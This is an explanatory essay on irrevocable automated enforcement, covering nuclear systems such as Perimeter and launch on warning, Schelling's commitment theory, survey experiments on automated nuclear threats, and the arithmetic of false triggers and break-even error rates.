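# Irrevocable Automated Enforcement and the Risk of Escalation

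## What is irrevocable automated enforcement?

In irrevocable automated enforcement, people decide in advance how to respond to a rule violation, a machine carries out the response, and nobody can easily call it off. For example, stock exchanges stop trading when prices fall by a set amount, and programs on blockchains (ledgers that many computers keep in common) destroy part of a deposit when its owner breaks a rule. The Soviet Union reportedly built a system, Perimeter, to make nuclear retaliation possible even after an attack had killed its leaders. More recently, researchers have proposed automatic enforcement of limits on the computing power used for AI, agreements between states, and rules for AI agents (AI systems that act over many steps with little human direction).

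### A rule, a sensor, a trigger and a response

Any system of this kind has four parts. The rule sets out what people may not do. The sensor measures something about the world. The trigger is the measured condition that sets off the response, and the response is what then happens to the supposed violator.

A red-light camera system has a rule, a sensor, a trigger and a response. The rule forbids drivers to enter a junction on red, and the camera is the sensor. The trigger is a car crossing after the light has been red for longer than a short grace period, often 0.1 to 0.2 seconds according to *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015). The response is a ticket mailed to the car's registered owner, whom the system identifies from the number plate. A machine can enforce only its trigger, which stands in for the rule, and even in this simple case the two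 differ. The grace period lets some real violations through, and the owner may get a ticket when somebody else was driving.

Hartzog and colleagues define automated law enforcement as a computer system that takes input from unattended sensors, uses an algorithm to determine that a crime has happened or is about to happen, and then responds. They divide enforcement into surveillance, analysis and action, and note that designers can automate each to a different degree. In ordinary law, analysis is the longest stage because it includes the investigation, the trial and the sentencing. A fully automatic system replaces all three with a single test, so whoever writes that test in effect decides every future case in advance.

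The most extreme example is an imaginary device able to destroy all human life. *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (Kahn, 2014), a magazine's reprint of a passage that the American nuclear strategist published in 1960, describes it. The device would sit deep underground, connected through a computer to hundreds of sensors across the United States, and would go off if, say, five nuclear bombs exploded in the country. In a more ambitious version, the United States would also write a criminal code for the Soviet Union, listing in detail every act it must not commit, and the computer would blow up the world at any violation. Kahn did not want anybody to build this, but the thought experiment is still useful because all four parts are easy to identify and the response could hardly be more final.

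### Deciding, stopping and undoing

Descriptions of these systems tend to conflate three properties: how much of the decision a machine makes, whether anyone can stop the response once it is triggered, and whether anyone can undo its effects.

The terms for how much of a decision is left to a machine usually come from military writing. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) describes humans "in the loop", where the machine cannot act without a person's positive input, and humans "on the loop", where the machine acts while a person supervises and may step in. Under full autonomy, the machine runs for some period without supervision. None of these arrangements requires a sophisticated machine. Most of the automation the paper discusses follows if-then rules that human experts wrote, so it is dependable in predictable settings but often performs poorly in novel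 ones.

A system's official place on this scale can be misleading. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot missile battery shot down a British aircraft and killed both people aboard. The operators officially had the final say, but they chose to trust the system in the one minute they had to override it (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*). Horowitz and colleagues class the case as automation bias, the habit of deferring to a machine instead of using one's own judgment.

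An override is a person's or institution's power to halt or reverse a response. It matters who holds that power and for how long. In the accounts of Perimeter that Horowitz and colleagues gather, the system would wait between 15 minutes and an hour, and an order to halt during that time would stop the process. Once a ballistic missile has launched, no order can stop it.

Whether an enforcement action can be undone is a separate question. A court can refund a fine, and a bank can unfreeze an account, though the owner may have missed a payment in the meantime. Nobody can bring back a person who has been killed, and compensating the family does not count as reversal.

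These properties do not always occur together. In an execution, humans make every decision and a court can intervene until the last minutes, but the death cannot be undone. An automatic overdraft charge involves no human decision and the customer cannot block it, but a clerk can refund it the next morning. "Irrevocable" can therefore mean that nobody can stop a response or that nobody can undo it, and a claim that a response is irrevocable in one sense is not evidence that it is irrevocable in the other. The table places four systems on all three scales. The smart contract in its last row is a program on a blockchain that holds assets and transfers them when set conditions are met. Some smart contracts allow an administrator to pause or change them, but this one does not.

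| System | Who decides? | Can anybody stop the response after the trigger? | Can anybody undo the effects? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock-market halt | A machine, by a price threshold | It runs for a set time, then lapses | Largely; trading resumes, but trades missed meanwhile are lost |
| Launch on warning | National leaders, on the strength of sensor reports | Yes, until launch; nobody can recall the missiles | No |
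| Perimeter | Partly a machine; by most accounts, duty officers take the final step | Yes, until launch; not afterwards | No |
| Smart contract without an administrator | A program | No | Only if the recipient returns the assets or the network's members agree to rewrite the ledger |

Launch on warning means launching nuclear missiles after sensors report an attack but before the first warhead lands. It is a borderline case of irrevocable automated enforcement because a human makes the decision. According to Barrett's *False Alarms, True Dangers?* (2016), satellites scan for the hot exhaust of a launch and radar scans for missiles in flight. If the signs are convincing enough, the leaders receive a briefing and must choose whether to launch. The procedure still belongs in this category because the leaders have only minutes to decide, the response is ready in advance, and the missiles cannot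 be recalled.

Perimeter is harder to classify. Hammond and colleagues call it automatic and largely irrevocable. The account in Horowitz and colleagues relies on interviews with former Soviet officers, which suggest a semi-automatic system that passed launch authority to a few people in a bunker. The officers disagree about how much of it was automatic and whether it ever entered service. "Partly automatic" is therefore the safer label, though "irrevocable" fits well enough from the moment of launch.

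### Punishment, denial and pause

People mostly build these systems to deter. RAND, a US research organisation, describes deterrence in its monograph *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008) as convincing an adversary that an action will leave it worse off than holding back would. A threat can do this in two main ways. Punishment threatens harm that outweighs the act's expected benefit, while denial lowers that benefit by making the act unlikely to succeed or bring a gain.

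Automatic responses can punish violators or deny them the gain from a violation. Slashing, the automatic destruction of part of a deposit when its owner provably breaks a protocol rule, is a punishment. A computer chip that blocked a forbidden calculation would only deny the violator the gain. Many penalties do both. When a fine exceeds the profit from a violation, the part equal to the profit denies the gain and the rest is punishment.

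A trading halt does neither. It stops the activity for everybody, assigns no blame and leaves people's holdings where they were. It is meant to give people time to respond, and it may not deter anyone. Hammond and colleagues suggest something similar for groups of interacting AI systems, which would be forced to pause or return to earlier behaviour when the group's conduct passes a threshold.

The distinction helps explain why anyone would want a response that nobody can call off. A threat is credible if its target believes the other side will carry it out. Threats of punishment are harder to believe because punishment often hurts the punisher too and comes too late to prevent the violation. RAND observes that in a limited conflict the adversary may doubt the will behind such a threat, and that an adversary with much at stake will endure more pain anyway. It considers threats backed by a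 visible capacity for denial more reliable. A pause raises less doubt because it usually does little harm to the side that carries it out. The temptation to make a response irrevocable is therefore strongest for severe punishments, which also do the most damage when they go wrong.

### Errors and escalation

An automatic system can make two kinds of error. A false trigger is a response set off when no violation has occurred, such as the Patriot missile launch that destroyed a friendly aircraft. A missed violation is one that the system does not detect, such as when a car with mud over its number plate runs a red light. A false alarm becomes a false trigger only if it sets off the response. A watch officer who recognises that a missile warning is faulty can prevent a launch, but without the officer, every false alarm that meets the trigger condition becomes a false trigger.

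Designers can usually reduce false alarms by accepting more missed detections, or the reverse, and they don't all make the same choice. Horowitz and colleagues report that American officials worry first about a warning system showing an attack when there is none, while Chinese officials worry more about it missing a real one. The Chinese concern makes sense for a country that doubts its missiles would survive a first strike.

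The reaction to an error often turns it into a disaster. Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict, and RAND adds that the rise must cross a threshold that at least one of the parties considers significant. These thresholds are partly subjective, so one side can cross them without realizing it. The RAND monograph criticizes the popular image of escalation as a ladder, because climbing a ladder takes effort and doesn't happen by accident. It instead compares escalation to people picking their way across a steep slope, with the worst outcomes at the bottom.

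They separate three ways down:

- **Deliberate escalation** occurs when a party crosses a threshold knowingly, in the hope of gaining by it. Germany did so in the First World War when it began unrestricted submarine warfare to strangle the British war economy.
- **Inadvertent escalation** occurs when a party means to do what it does but fails to see that the other side will treat it as a serious step. In 1950 United Nations forces advanced into North Korea, having discounted the risk of Chinese intervention, and China sent in its army.
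- **Accidental escalation** begins with an act that nobody in charge intended. In August 1940 German bombers hit London by mistake, and British aircraft raided Berlin the following night.

Automated enforcement can lead to all three. A false trigger that harms an innocent party is an accident in this sense, and the victim may respond as if it were an attack. A response that works exactly as designed can still cause inadvertent escalation if the target didn't understand that the act was forbidden or sees the penalty as far more severe than the designers did. A target that understands both the rule and the penalty may still deliberately violate the rule or attack the enforcement system.

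Of these kinds of escalation, a threat can discourage only the deliberate kind, because somebody is weighing the costs. RAND argues that preventing inadvertent escalation requires explanation before fear, since the party at fault does not know that it is making a choice. A published rule may therefore help where a harsher penalty would not. The remedies for accidents are training, discipline and control over one's own forces. Making a response impossible to stop adds nothing to these remedies and removes the chance to halt an accident partway through.

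### The central question

Hammond and colleagues define a commitment as something that binds an actor to a course of action it either cannot abandon or can abandon only at great loss to itself. They warn that handing deterrent threats to AI agents removes humans from the decision, which could be disastrous after a false alarm. They also see why people would do it, since such a commitment may be believable only to the extent that no human can intervene, even to correct a mistake.

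Kahn's work already contains this conflict. According to a Hudson Institute paper, he wanted a deterrent to be frightening, persuasive, cheap, unlikely to go off by accident, "inexorable" and "controllable". It is hard to make a deterrent more inexorable without making it less controllable. The Doomsday Machine is as inexorable as a deterrent can be. Kahn accepted that it gave deterrence the best chance of working, but he rejected it because a failure would kill too many people and nobody could intervene. He thought restoring human control would not make the machine acceptable, because no government would pay to give a few people that much power over everyone else.

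Most real proposals threaten far less than the end of the world, and for them the answer is less obvious. It depends on how much more effective the threat is when nobody can withdraw it, how often the system will trigger by mistake, how much harm a mistaken response does before anyone can repair it, and what the target does next.

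## Why can giving up the power to relent make a threat stronger?

Punishment often hurts the punisher and comes too late to prevent the violation, so a target may expect the punisher not to carry out the threat. The threat then fails to deter the target. One solution is to remove the punisher's choice in advance.

### A game with two moves

Suppose a potential violator chooses whether to obey a rule. If it breaks the rule, an enforcer then chooses whether to punish it or relent. The table gives made-up payoffs for each party, where a higher number is better for that party.

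| Outcome | Violator's payoff | Enforcer's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The violator complies | 0 | 0 |
| The violator breaks the rule and the enforcer relents | 4 | −3 |
| The violator breaks the rule and the enforcer punishes | −10 | −8 |

The game can be solved backward from the last move. After a violation, the enforcer gets −8 by punishing and −3 by relenting, so it relents. The violator foresees this and breaks the rule, since doing so yields 4 and complying yields 0. The enforcer ends up with −3 even though it could impose a punishment far larger than the violator's gain.

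Now suppose the enforcer first installs a machine that punishes every violation and that nobody can stop. This is precommitment, which means binding oneself now to a later action that one might not then want to take. The violator would get −10 by violating and 0 by complying, so it complies. The machine never has to act, and the enforcer gets 0 instead of −3. The enforcer does better because it can no longer relent, which it would otherwise have chosen to do.

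The violator does not have to be certain of punishment to be deterred. If it puts the probability of punishment at q, its expected payoff from a violation is 4(1 − q) − 10q = 4 − 14q, which is negative when q exceeds 2/7, or about 29 per cent.

But the machine leaves the enforcer worse off when deterrence fails. Some violators will break the rule whatever the penalty, and against them the enforcer now gets −8 instead of −3. If they make up a share u of potential violators, the machine gives the enforcer −8u on average, while discretion gives it −3 because everybody violates. The machine is better only while u is below 3/8, and even this assumes that it never punishes anyone by mistake.

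### Schelling's argument

The American economist Thomas Schelling (1960) argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* that a bargainer can gain power over an adversary by irreversibly giving up some freedom of choice. In one of his examples, a seller knows that a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. The seller must now accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

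Schelling himself points out that the seller can find the third party to the bet and offer a small sum to release the buyer. A commitment therefore holds only if whoever could cancel it refuses to do so, and an irrevocable machine is attractive partly because nobody can be bribed or persuaded to cancel the threat. Schelling also observes that once a threat has failed to deter, both sides have an interest in undoing it before anybody carries it out. A target that expects this has a reason to violate the rule and then negotiate.

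He borrows a term from the law of accidents, saying that a commitment leaves the other side with the "last clear chance" to avoid the damage. If one driver speeds up until he can no longer stop, and the other realises it, the other has to yield.

Strategists usually illustrate this with the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Each driver wants to go straight if the other will swerve, and to swerve if the other will go straight, so the payoffs alone do not determine who gives way. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to, as long as they see it happen and can still steer. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) takes this image from a later book by Schelling and applies it to nuclear crises, where giving a computer launch authority would be like throwing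 out the wheel.

Few people would believe a government that threatened certain mutual destruction over a small territory. Schelling's own answer to this problem was a less drastic "threat that leaves something to chance", in which the threatener creates a real risk of disaster that it does not fully control. He gave the example of two people in a rowing boat. If one says "row, or I'll drown us both", the other will not believe him, but may well pick up the oars if he starts rocking the boat, because it could tip over without anybody deciding to tip it. Schelling thought limited war worked the same way, because accidents and misjudgments could turn it into a general war that nobody chose.

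A smaller risk also does less harm if the threatener has misread its opponent. If the machine in the game above punishes only 30 per cent of violations, at random, the violator expects −0.2 from breaking the rule and still complies. The enforcer loses 4.5 on average, instead of 8, against a violator that nothing can deter. However, a violator that gained 5 instead of 4 would break the rule. Schelling likewise warns that too much safety can spoil the threat.

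The case for small risks is even stronger when a threat is meant to make an adversary act, such as by withdrawing its troops, because the danger begins before the adversary has had time to obey. Schelling imagines a black box with a roulette wheel inside that spins once a day and starts a total war if the wrong number comes up. Its owner cannot switch it off until the adversary complies. If the risk were 1 per cent a week, the chance of war within ten weeks would be just under 10 per cent, which leaves time for a retreat. In a footnote he suggests that the tactic may be less risky the more automatic the box is, since the adversary has less reason to hold out and test its owner's nerve. This is one of the few arguments that automation could make a dangerous threat safer, and it depends on an adversary who understands the box and can comply quickly.

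### Tying hands and sinking costs

Governments can make threats believable without automated enforcement. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), the political scientist James Fearon sorted their methods into two groups. Leaders tie their hands when they create penalties that they will suffer only if they fail to follow through. These are typically "audience costs", which voters and other domestic groups impose on a leader who backs down. Leaders sink costs when they pay in advance, for example by mobilising troops.

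Staking reputation and spending in advance work differently in the game above. If the enforcer stakes its reputation so that relenting lowers its payoff by an extra 6, relenting yields −9 and punishing still yields −8, so it will punish. If it instead spends 6 on mobilisation beforehand, both payoffs fall by 6 and it will still relent. This sunk cost can deter only by showing that the enforcer cares more about the issue than the target had thought, since an enforcer that cared little would not have spent the 6.

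In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, because a leader whose threat succeeds never suffers the penalty for backing down. But a leader with tied hands may have to fight when the threat fails.

Public opinion may also bind leaders only loosely to their threats. Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf (2024), in *The “Commitment Trap” Revisited*, surveyed 1,000 US citizens about nuclear threats. Respondents disapproved of a leader who backed down from an explicit threat, but not of one who backed down from an ambiguous threat. They also objected more to a leader using nuclear weapons than to one being caught bluffing. If that holds in a real crisis, a leader worried about voters would often do better to back down, and an adversary could work this out.

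Audience costs, which depend on voters, discourage relenting, but a machine with no override makes it impossible. Schwartz and Horowitz quote the political scientist Dan Reiter, who calls handing a commitment to a computer perhaps "the most extreme form of tying hands", because the computer would carry out the act even if it were suicidal.

### Conditions for deterrence

The argument for precommitment needs several things to be true of the target:

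- It knows that the device exists and what will trigger it.
- It believes that the device is switched on and that nobody will stop it. As the game showed, it can have doubts, provided that the remaining risk outweighs its gain.
- It can control its own compliance. Schelling mentions aggressors whose operations have too much momentum to stop, or whose allies act beyond their control.
- It values what the punishment would take away. Threats often fail to control madmen and small children, in Schelling's comparison, and a driver with visibly complete insurance has less reason to give way.
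- It has not bound itself first. A threat against somebody who is already committed to the act can only make the mutual damage certain.

Schelling adds that a threat of destruction also depends on the threatener's implicit promise not to destroy a target that complies. A target that doubts this promise has less reason to obey, and false triggers weaken the promise because they could destroy a target that has complied.

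The first condition rules out a secret device. The target decides based on what it expects to happen, and a device it doesn't know about can't change that expectation. In the two-move game, the violator would still expect a payoff of 4 and break the rule. The machine would then deliver −10 to the violator and −8 to the enforcer, the worst outcome for both. The enforcer would have given up its freedom to relent without deterring the violation. The Soviet Union makes this mistake in the film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964). It has switched on a doomsday machine but has not yet announced it when American bombers set out.

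A state that announces it has automated its nuclear launches may also struggle to convince others, as Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) explain in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, a magazine article about their research. Political leaders dislike giving up control over important decisions, so the claim is implausible to begin with. Publishing the program's source code would help prove the claim, but could also reveal the program's weaknesses to an enemy. And if automation does bring leverage, a state has a strong reason to pretend, since a successful bluff would bring the same leverage without the danger.

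They suggest some partial remedies. Leaders could stake their reputation on a public statement, and the target's spies might confirm it. The claim would also be easier to believe from a government that was losing a war or did not trust its own generals. Each of these would make the target think the claim is more likely to be true, though not certain, which may be enough when the punishment is nuclear.

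### Testing the idea on British voters and MPs

There is almost no historical data on automated nuclear threats used to coerce another state, so Schwartz and Horowitz ran survey experiments. In their scenario, set in 2030, the war in Ukraine ended in 2025, Vladimir Putin still leads Russia, and Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Putin publicly threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in the United Kingdom and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia.

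Respondents read one of two versions of this threat. In the first, Putin would make the final decision. In the second, a computer would make it, and Russian AI systems would launch automatically if early-warning sensors detected a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence had confirmed the order, and in the automated version, the system was on. The researchers then asked how likely Russia was to use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, whether respondents would support crossing it, and how likely Russia was to use a nuclear weapon by mistake even if NATO held back.

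The wording in the first study was strong, since a real system might well include an override. The second study omitted the sentences about who makes the final decision from both versions, which made the contrast less stark. The third study used this softer wording with Members of Parliament. Because so few MPs took part, each read both versions, in random order.

| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
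|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 800 UK citizens | About 1,060 UK citizens | 117 UK MPs |
| Date | September 2023 | February 2024 | October 2024 |
| Wording about the final decision | Included | Removed | Removed |
| Effect of automation on the perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | Up 12.3 points | Up | No significant change |
| Effect on support for crossing the line | Down | Down, but not statistically significant | Down about 9 points |
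| Effect on the perceived chance of an accidental launch | Up more than 13 points | Up | No significant change |

In Study 1, 20 per cent of those who read the automated version strongly opposed crossing the line, against 10.9 per cent of those who read the other version. Even so, between 42 and 47 per cent supported crossing it. The researchers expected automation to make Russia seem more threatening and to raise support for military spending, but it did neither. They suggest that any nuclear threat had already raised both measures close to their maximum.

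In theory, automation makes punishment seem more likely, and people therefore back down. Only Study 1, which used the strongest wording, found both effects. In Study 2, people believed the automated threat more but were not clearly more willing to give in. The MPs were more willing to give in, although they did not believe the automated threat more. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), an earlier version of the research, puts their average estimate of the chance of nuclear use at 38.5 per cent for the ordinary threat and 39.1 per cent for the automated one.

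The researchers offer two explanations for the MPs' answers. The MPs may have felt less sure of their estimate when a computer was in charge, and preferred to avoid the worst outcome. Or they may have thought that an unprecedented automated threat would give them a better excuse to offer voters for backing down. The study tested neither explanation, and the second has little to do with the threat's credibility.

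The accident results are less favourable to the theory. A target has a reason to obey only if obeying makes it safer, so the threat's strength depends on how much riskier it is to cross the line than to stay behind it. In Study 1, automation raised the risk of crossing by about 12 points and the risk of staying behind by about 13. On those averages, obeying an automated system made the target no safer, relative to crossing, than obeying Putin did. Among the MPs, the gap between the two risks was about 12 points for the ordinary threat and about 11 for the automated one. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of accidents might encourage a target to back down anyway. This is plausible if backing down would end the crisis and get the system switched off, but the scenario included no such assurance.

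In the preprint, making the nuclear threat explicit increased the MPs' opposition to crossing the line about twice as much as automating it did. All respondents first read a vaguer warning from Putin that did not mention nuclear use. Moving from this warning to an explicit nuclear threat raised the MPs' opposition by 0.39 points on a seven-point scale, and automating the explicit threat raised it by another 0.18.

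None of the three studies isolates the effect of irrevocability. They compare a human decision with an automated one, but don't compare the same automated system with and without an override. The softer wording in Study 2 left open the possibility of an override, and the public still found the automated threat more believable. This hints that automation can make a threat more credible even if the threat can still be stopped, but the studies were not designed to test this.

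Schwartz and Horowitz give some reason to think that the public's answers carry over to politicians, citing a review of 162 paired experiments in which members of the public and elites nearly always reacted in the same direction. But real crises differ from surveys in other ways. Respondents knew from the scenario that the system was switched on, whereas doubt about this would probably dominate an actual crisis. Their answers had no consequences for them, and they answered alone, without military advice or the chance to negotiate, stall or make a counter-threat. Few of the MPs would have any part in the decision. Schwartz and Horowitz call the changes in attitude "meaningful but modest".

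The experiments also gave the device to an aggressor, whose "rule" was that nobody may rescue Estonia. Precommitment helps make a threat believable, whoever uses it.

### Committing to a signal

In the cases discussed so far, the device carries out the punishment. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues, September 2026) models a different use of commitment, in which a state commits to a way of showing its resolve but stays free to decide whether to fight.

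Their model has a defender that holds a prize and a challenger that may attack to get it. The defender is either resolved, meaning it values the prize enough to fight for it, or unresolved, meaning it would rather give the prize up. Only the defender knows which. Only the challenger knows how much it wants the prize, and some challengers want it enough to attack even a resolved defender. The defender sends a signal, the challenger decides whether to attack, and the defender, if attacked, decides whether to fight.

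The model includes two kinds of signal, "burning money" (Fearon's sunk cost) and "burning bridges" (his tied hands). A resolved defender who burns money without committing itself must burn enough to deter unresolved defenders from doing the same. Suppose the prize is worth 10 to an unresolved defender and 40 per cent of challengers would stay away if they were sure of a fight. A successful bluff is then worth 4 on average, so a resolved defender must burn at least 4 to distinguish itself.

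Sawada and colleagues then let the defender commit to a rule before it learns how resolved it will be. The rule, which the challenger can see, fixes the signal the defender will send in each case. An unresolved defender can no longer imitate a resolved one, because the rule forces it to send a different signal. The signals now only have to be distinguishable, so the defender can use the least burdensome visible action. If the defender is more likely than not to be resolved, the best rule reverses the usual meaning of the signals. A resolved defender does nothing and an unresolved one takes on the small burden of acting, so inaction shows resolve.

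The main result depends on how large a penalty for backing down the defender can impose on itself. If it can impose a large one, committing itself to fighting still gives it the highest payoff, but sometimes leads to more wars. In the example, suppose that fighting is worth −2 to an unresolved defender. If it commits itself to fighting, it keeps the prize 40 per cent of the time and fights 60 per cent of the time, for an average payoff of 2.8. Giving up the prize would yield 0, so the defender commits itself and fights wars that it would otherwise have avoided by conceding.

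If the defender can create only small audience costs (penalties for backing down), committing to a signalling rule raises its payoff and lowers the probability of war. Small audience costs leave room for bluffing, so challengers sometimes test a defender they suspect of bluffing and find that it is willing to fight. Sawada and colleagues think this case may be the more realistic one, since studies have found little evidence that audience costs are usually large enough to force a leader to follow through on a threat.

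One proposal is to use laws and automated algorithms to make the commitment hold. A law could prescribe which costly measures the armed forces take under which conditions, much as the American DEFCON alert levels already link levels of threat to set preparations. An algorithm could assess the state's resolve and carry out the matching action, such as using up ammunition where it would hurt nobody. The proposal cites Schwartz and Horowitz as evidence that people see automation as a commitment, but their results with MPs support this only weakly.

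The model assumes perfect commitment, and Sawada and colleagues leave to later work the case in which a government can alter the plan or interfere with the algorithm. Measuring resolve may be the harder problem in practice. No sensor can detect how much a government values a piece of territory, and a government that lacked resolve would have a strong motive to feed the algorithm information that overstated it. A system that wrongly marked a resolved defender as weak would not launch an attack itself, but it could encourage an adversary to attack.

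## How many errors can an automatic penalty bear?

Real sensors make mistakes, so a machine built to punish every violation will sometimes punish parties who committed none. The case for such a machine assumed that this never happens. The number of false triggers a system can bear ranges from none to many, depending mainly on how rare violations are, how much harm the response does, and whether the parties must keep dealing with each other afterwards.

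### Rare violations, common false alarms

If a system makes a million checks and 1 in 10,000 concerns a real violation, there are 100 violations and 999,900 innocent cases. A detector that catches 99 per cent of violations will raise 99 correct alarms. If it also wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the innocent cases, it will raise about 1,000 false ones, so only 9 per cent of its alarms will be real.

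More generally, let b be the base rate (the share of checks that concern a real violation), d the share of violations that the detector catches, and f the share of innocent cases that it flags. The chance that an alarm is real is then

bd / [bd + (1 − b)f].

People who hear that a detector is "99 per cent accurate" tend to forget about b, a mistake psychologists call the base-rate fallacy. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson applied the point to software that watches computer systems for break-ins and concluded that, on reasonable assumptions, the false-alarm rate is what limits such a detector. The same is true of the numbers above. Catching every violation would raise the share of alarms that are real only from 9.0 to 9.1 per cent, while wrongly flagging 1 innocent case in 10,000, instead of 1 in 1,000, would raise it to about half.

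Successful deterrence makes alarms less trustworthy. If the threat of punishment cuts violations to a tenth, the detector raises about 10 correct alarms and still about 1,000 false ones, so only about 1 per cent of alarms are correct. If the threat deterred everybody, all the alarms would be false.

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the dilemma this creates for a network manager. Acting on every alarm is wasteful because so many are false, but ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. The paper proposes waiting before responding, which a machine that must respond to each alarm at once cannot do.

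Another remedy is to require two detectors to agree. If their errors are independent, both will catch 98 of the 100 violations, and both will wrongly flag the same innocent case about once in a million checks. About 99 per cent of joint alarms are then real, but the pair misses one more violation than a single detector would.

However, independence is a strong assumption. Two radars may run the same software, or two monitors may read the same corrupted log. An unusual but innocent event may also look like a violation to any detector. In the table, each detector's false-alarm rate stays at 0.1 per cent, while the share of those false alarms with a common cause varies.

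| Share of each detector's false alarms with a common cause | False joint alarms per million checks | Share of joint alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 11 | 90% |
| 1 in 10 | 101 | 49% |
| Half | 500 | 16% |

If a common cause is behind only a tenth of the false alarms, it multiplies the joint false alarms by a hundred. Adding a third detector with the same weakness would leave the share of alarms that are real at about 49 per cent. Engineers can measure each detector's error rate thoroughly and still not know how often the detectors fail together, because measuring a joint failure rate of one in a million checks would take many millions of tests.

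### What errors do to the incentive to comply

A system whose alarms are 91 per cent false may still deter, because deterrence depends on how much breaking the rule raises the target's chance of punishment, not on what share of all alarms are real.

Call the penalty F and the target's gain from a violation g. Let p1 be the chance of punishment for a guilty party and p0 the chance for an innocent one. A target that complies expects to lose p0F. A target that breaks the rule expects g − p1F. It therefore complies only if

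(p1 − p0)F ≥ g.

If the penalty F is 100 and the gain from breaking the rule g is 60, a system that punishes 90 per cent of the guilty and 5 per cent of the innocent deters the target, because breaking the rule raises its expected penalty by 0.85 × 100, or 85. If the system punishes 35 per cent of the innocent, the increase is only 55 and the target breaks the rule, even though its chance of being punished for doing so is still 90 per cent. Raising the penalty to 120 would restore deterrence, but would also raise an innocent party's expected loss from 35 to 42. No penalty is large enough to deter if the system punishes the innocent as often as the guilty (p1 = p0).

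Raising the false-alarm rate p0 by one percentage point weakens deterrence here as much as lowering the detection rate p1 by one point. Rizzolli and Stanca (2012) describe this as the standard result in the economics of law enforcement, which treats convicting an innocent person as equivalent to acquitting a guilty one because both weaken deterrence equally. But in the million checks above, a one-point drop in detection lets one more violator escape, while a one-point rise in false alarms means that about 10,000 more innocent parties are punished.

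For a single check with that detector, p1 − p0 is 0.99 − 0.001, so errors hardly weaken the incentive. They matter much more when the system checks the same target repeatedly and the target can suffer the penalty only once, as with destruction or a permanent ban, because a target that expects to be punished eventually has little reason to comply in the meantime. Over 1,000 checks, a target that always complies has a 63 per cent chance of at least one false trigger. If it commits one violation, its chance of punishment rises to 99.6 per cent. The difference is only 36 percentage points, so the penalty must be at least 2.7 times the gain to deter the violation. Over 5,000 checks, the difference is less than one percentage point, and the penalty must be about 150 times the gain.

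### The break-even rate

A system that deters violations may still not be worth having. Suppose the threat cuts the yearly chance of a violation from v0 to v1. A violation does harm H, and each response does total damage C, counting damage to everybody. False triggers occur r times a year.

Without the system, the expected yearly loss is v0H. With it, the loss has three parts: v1H from the remaining violations, v1C from punishing them, and rC from false triggers. The system is worth having only if r is below

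[(v0 − v1)H − v1C] / C.

Suppose a threat cuts the yearly chance of violation from 10 per cent to 2 per cent, with H at 100 and C at 50. Deterrence then prevents an expected loss of 8 a year, and punishing actual violations causes an expected loss of 1, so the net benefit is 7 before counting errors. Each false trigger causes a loss of 50, so the threat breaks even at 0.14 false triggers a year, or about one every seven years. Only C changes in the next table.

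| Cost of one response (C) | Break-even rate of false triggers |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.78 a year |
| 50 | 0.14 a year, or one in 7 years |
| 200 | 0.02 a year, or one in 50 years |
| 400 | Zero |
| 1,000 | None is low enough |

The tolerable error rate falls faster than the harm from the response rises. Making the response four times as harmful, from 50 to 200, cuts the tolerable rate to a seventh, because a more harmful response also does more harm when it punishes real violations. Above 400, the part of the table where Kahn's Doomsday Machine belongs, even a machine that never made a mistake would do more harm than good, because punishing the real violations, which occur in 2 per cent of years, would do more harm than deterrence prevents.

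The cost of punishment also explains why a society might fear wrongful punishment more than wrongful acquittal, even if both weaken deterrence equally. Acquitting a guilty person at least saves the cost of prison. Rizzolli and Saraceno (2013) build on this point and quote the legal scholar Richard Posner, who thought that one mistaken conviction probably costs society as much as several mistaken acquittals.

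The formula favours the machine in several ways. It assumes that the alternative never punishes anybody, and so never deters anybody. If people who can relent instead held violations to 4 per cent a year and punished each one at the same cost of 50, their expected loss would be 0.04 × 150, or 6 a year, compared with 3 for the machine before counting mistakes. The machine could then make at most 0.06 more false triggers a year than the people, less than half the earlier figure.

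It also treats v1 as fixed, although false triggers weaken the incentive to comply. If they raised the chance of violation from 2 per cent to 4, the break-even rate in the original example would fall from 0.14 to 0.08. It also treats a mistaken response as no more harmful than a correct one. An innocent victim may well retaliate, and if that tripled the harm from each mistake, the original rate of 0.14 would fall to about 0.05.

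A system that checks often needs a very low error rate per check to meet a yearly limit on false triggers. If it checks once a minute, it makes about 526,000 checks a year, so a limit of 0.14 false triggers a year allows one error in about 3.75 million checks. At that frequency, the detector with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent would go off falsely about 526 times a year.

Showing that a system is good enough also takes time. A system with a true rate of 0.14 false triggers a year would have about a 5 per cent chance of running for 21 years without one, so a clean record needs to be about that long to be strong evidence that the rate is lower. For a limit of 0.02 a year, the record needs to be 150 years long. A new kind of enforcement system starts with no record, whereas nuclear warning systems have decades of recorded false alarms.

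### Permanent penalties between parties who must keep dealing

States, firms and trading partners deal with each other again after a punishment, and a punishment triggered by mistake can damage those later dealings. Game theorists study this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose each round whether to cooperate or defect. Defecting always gives a player a better result in that round, but both players do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. The threat of retaliation in later rounds can therefore make cooperation worthwhile.

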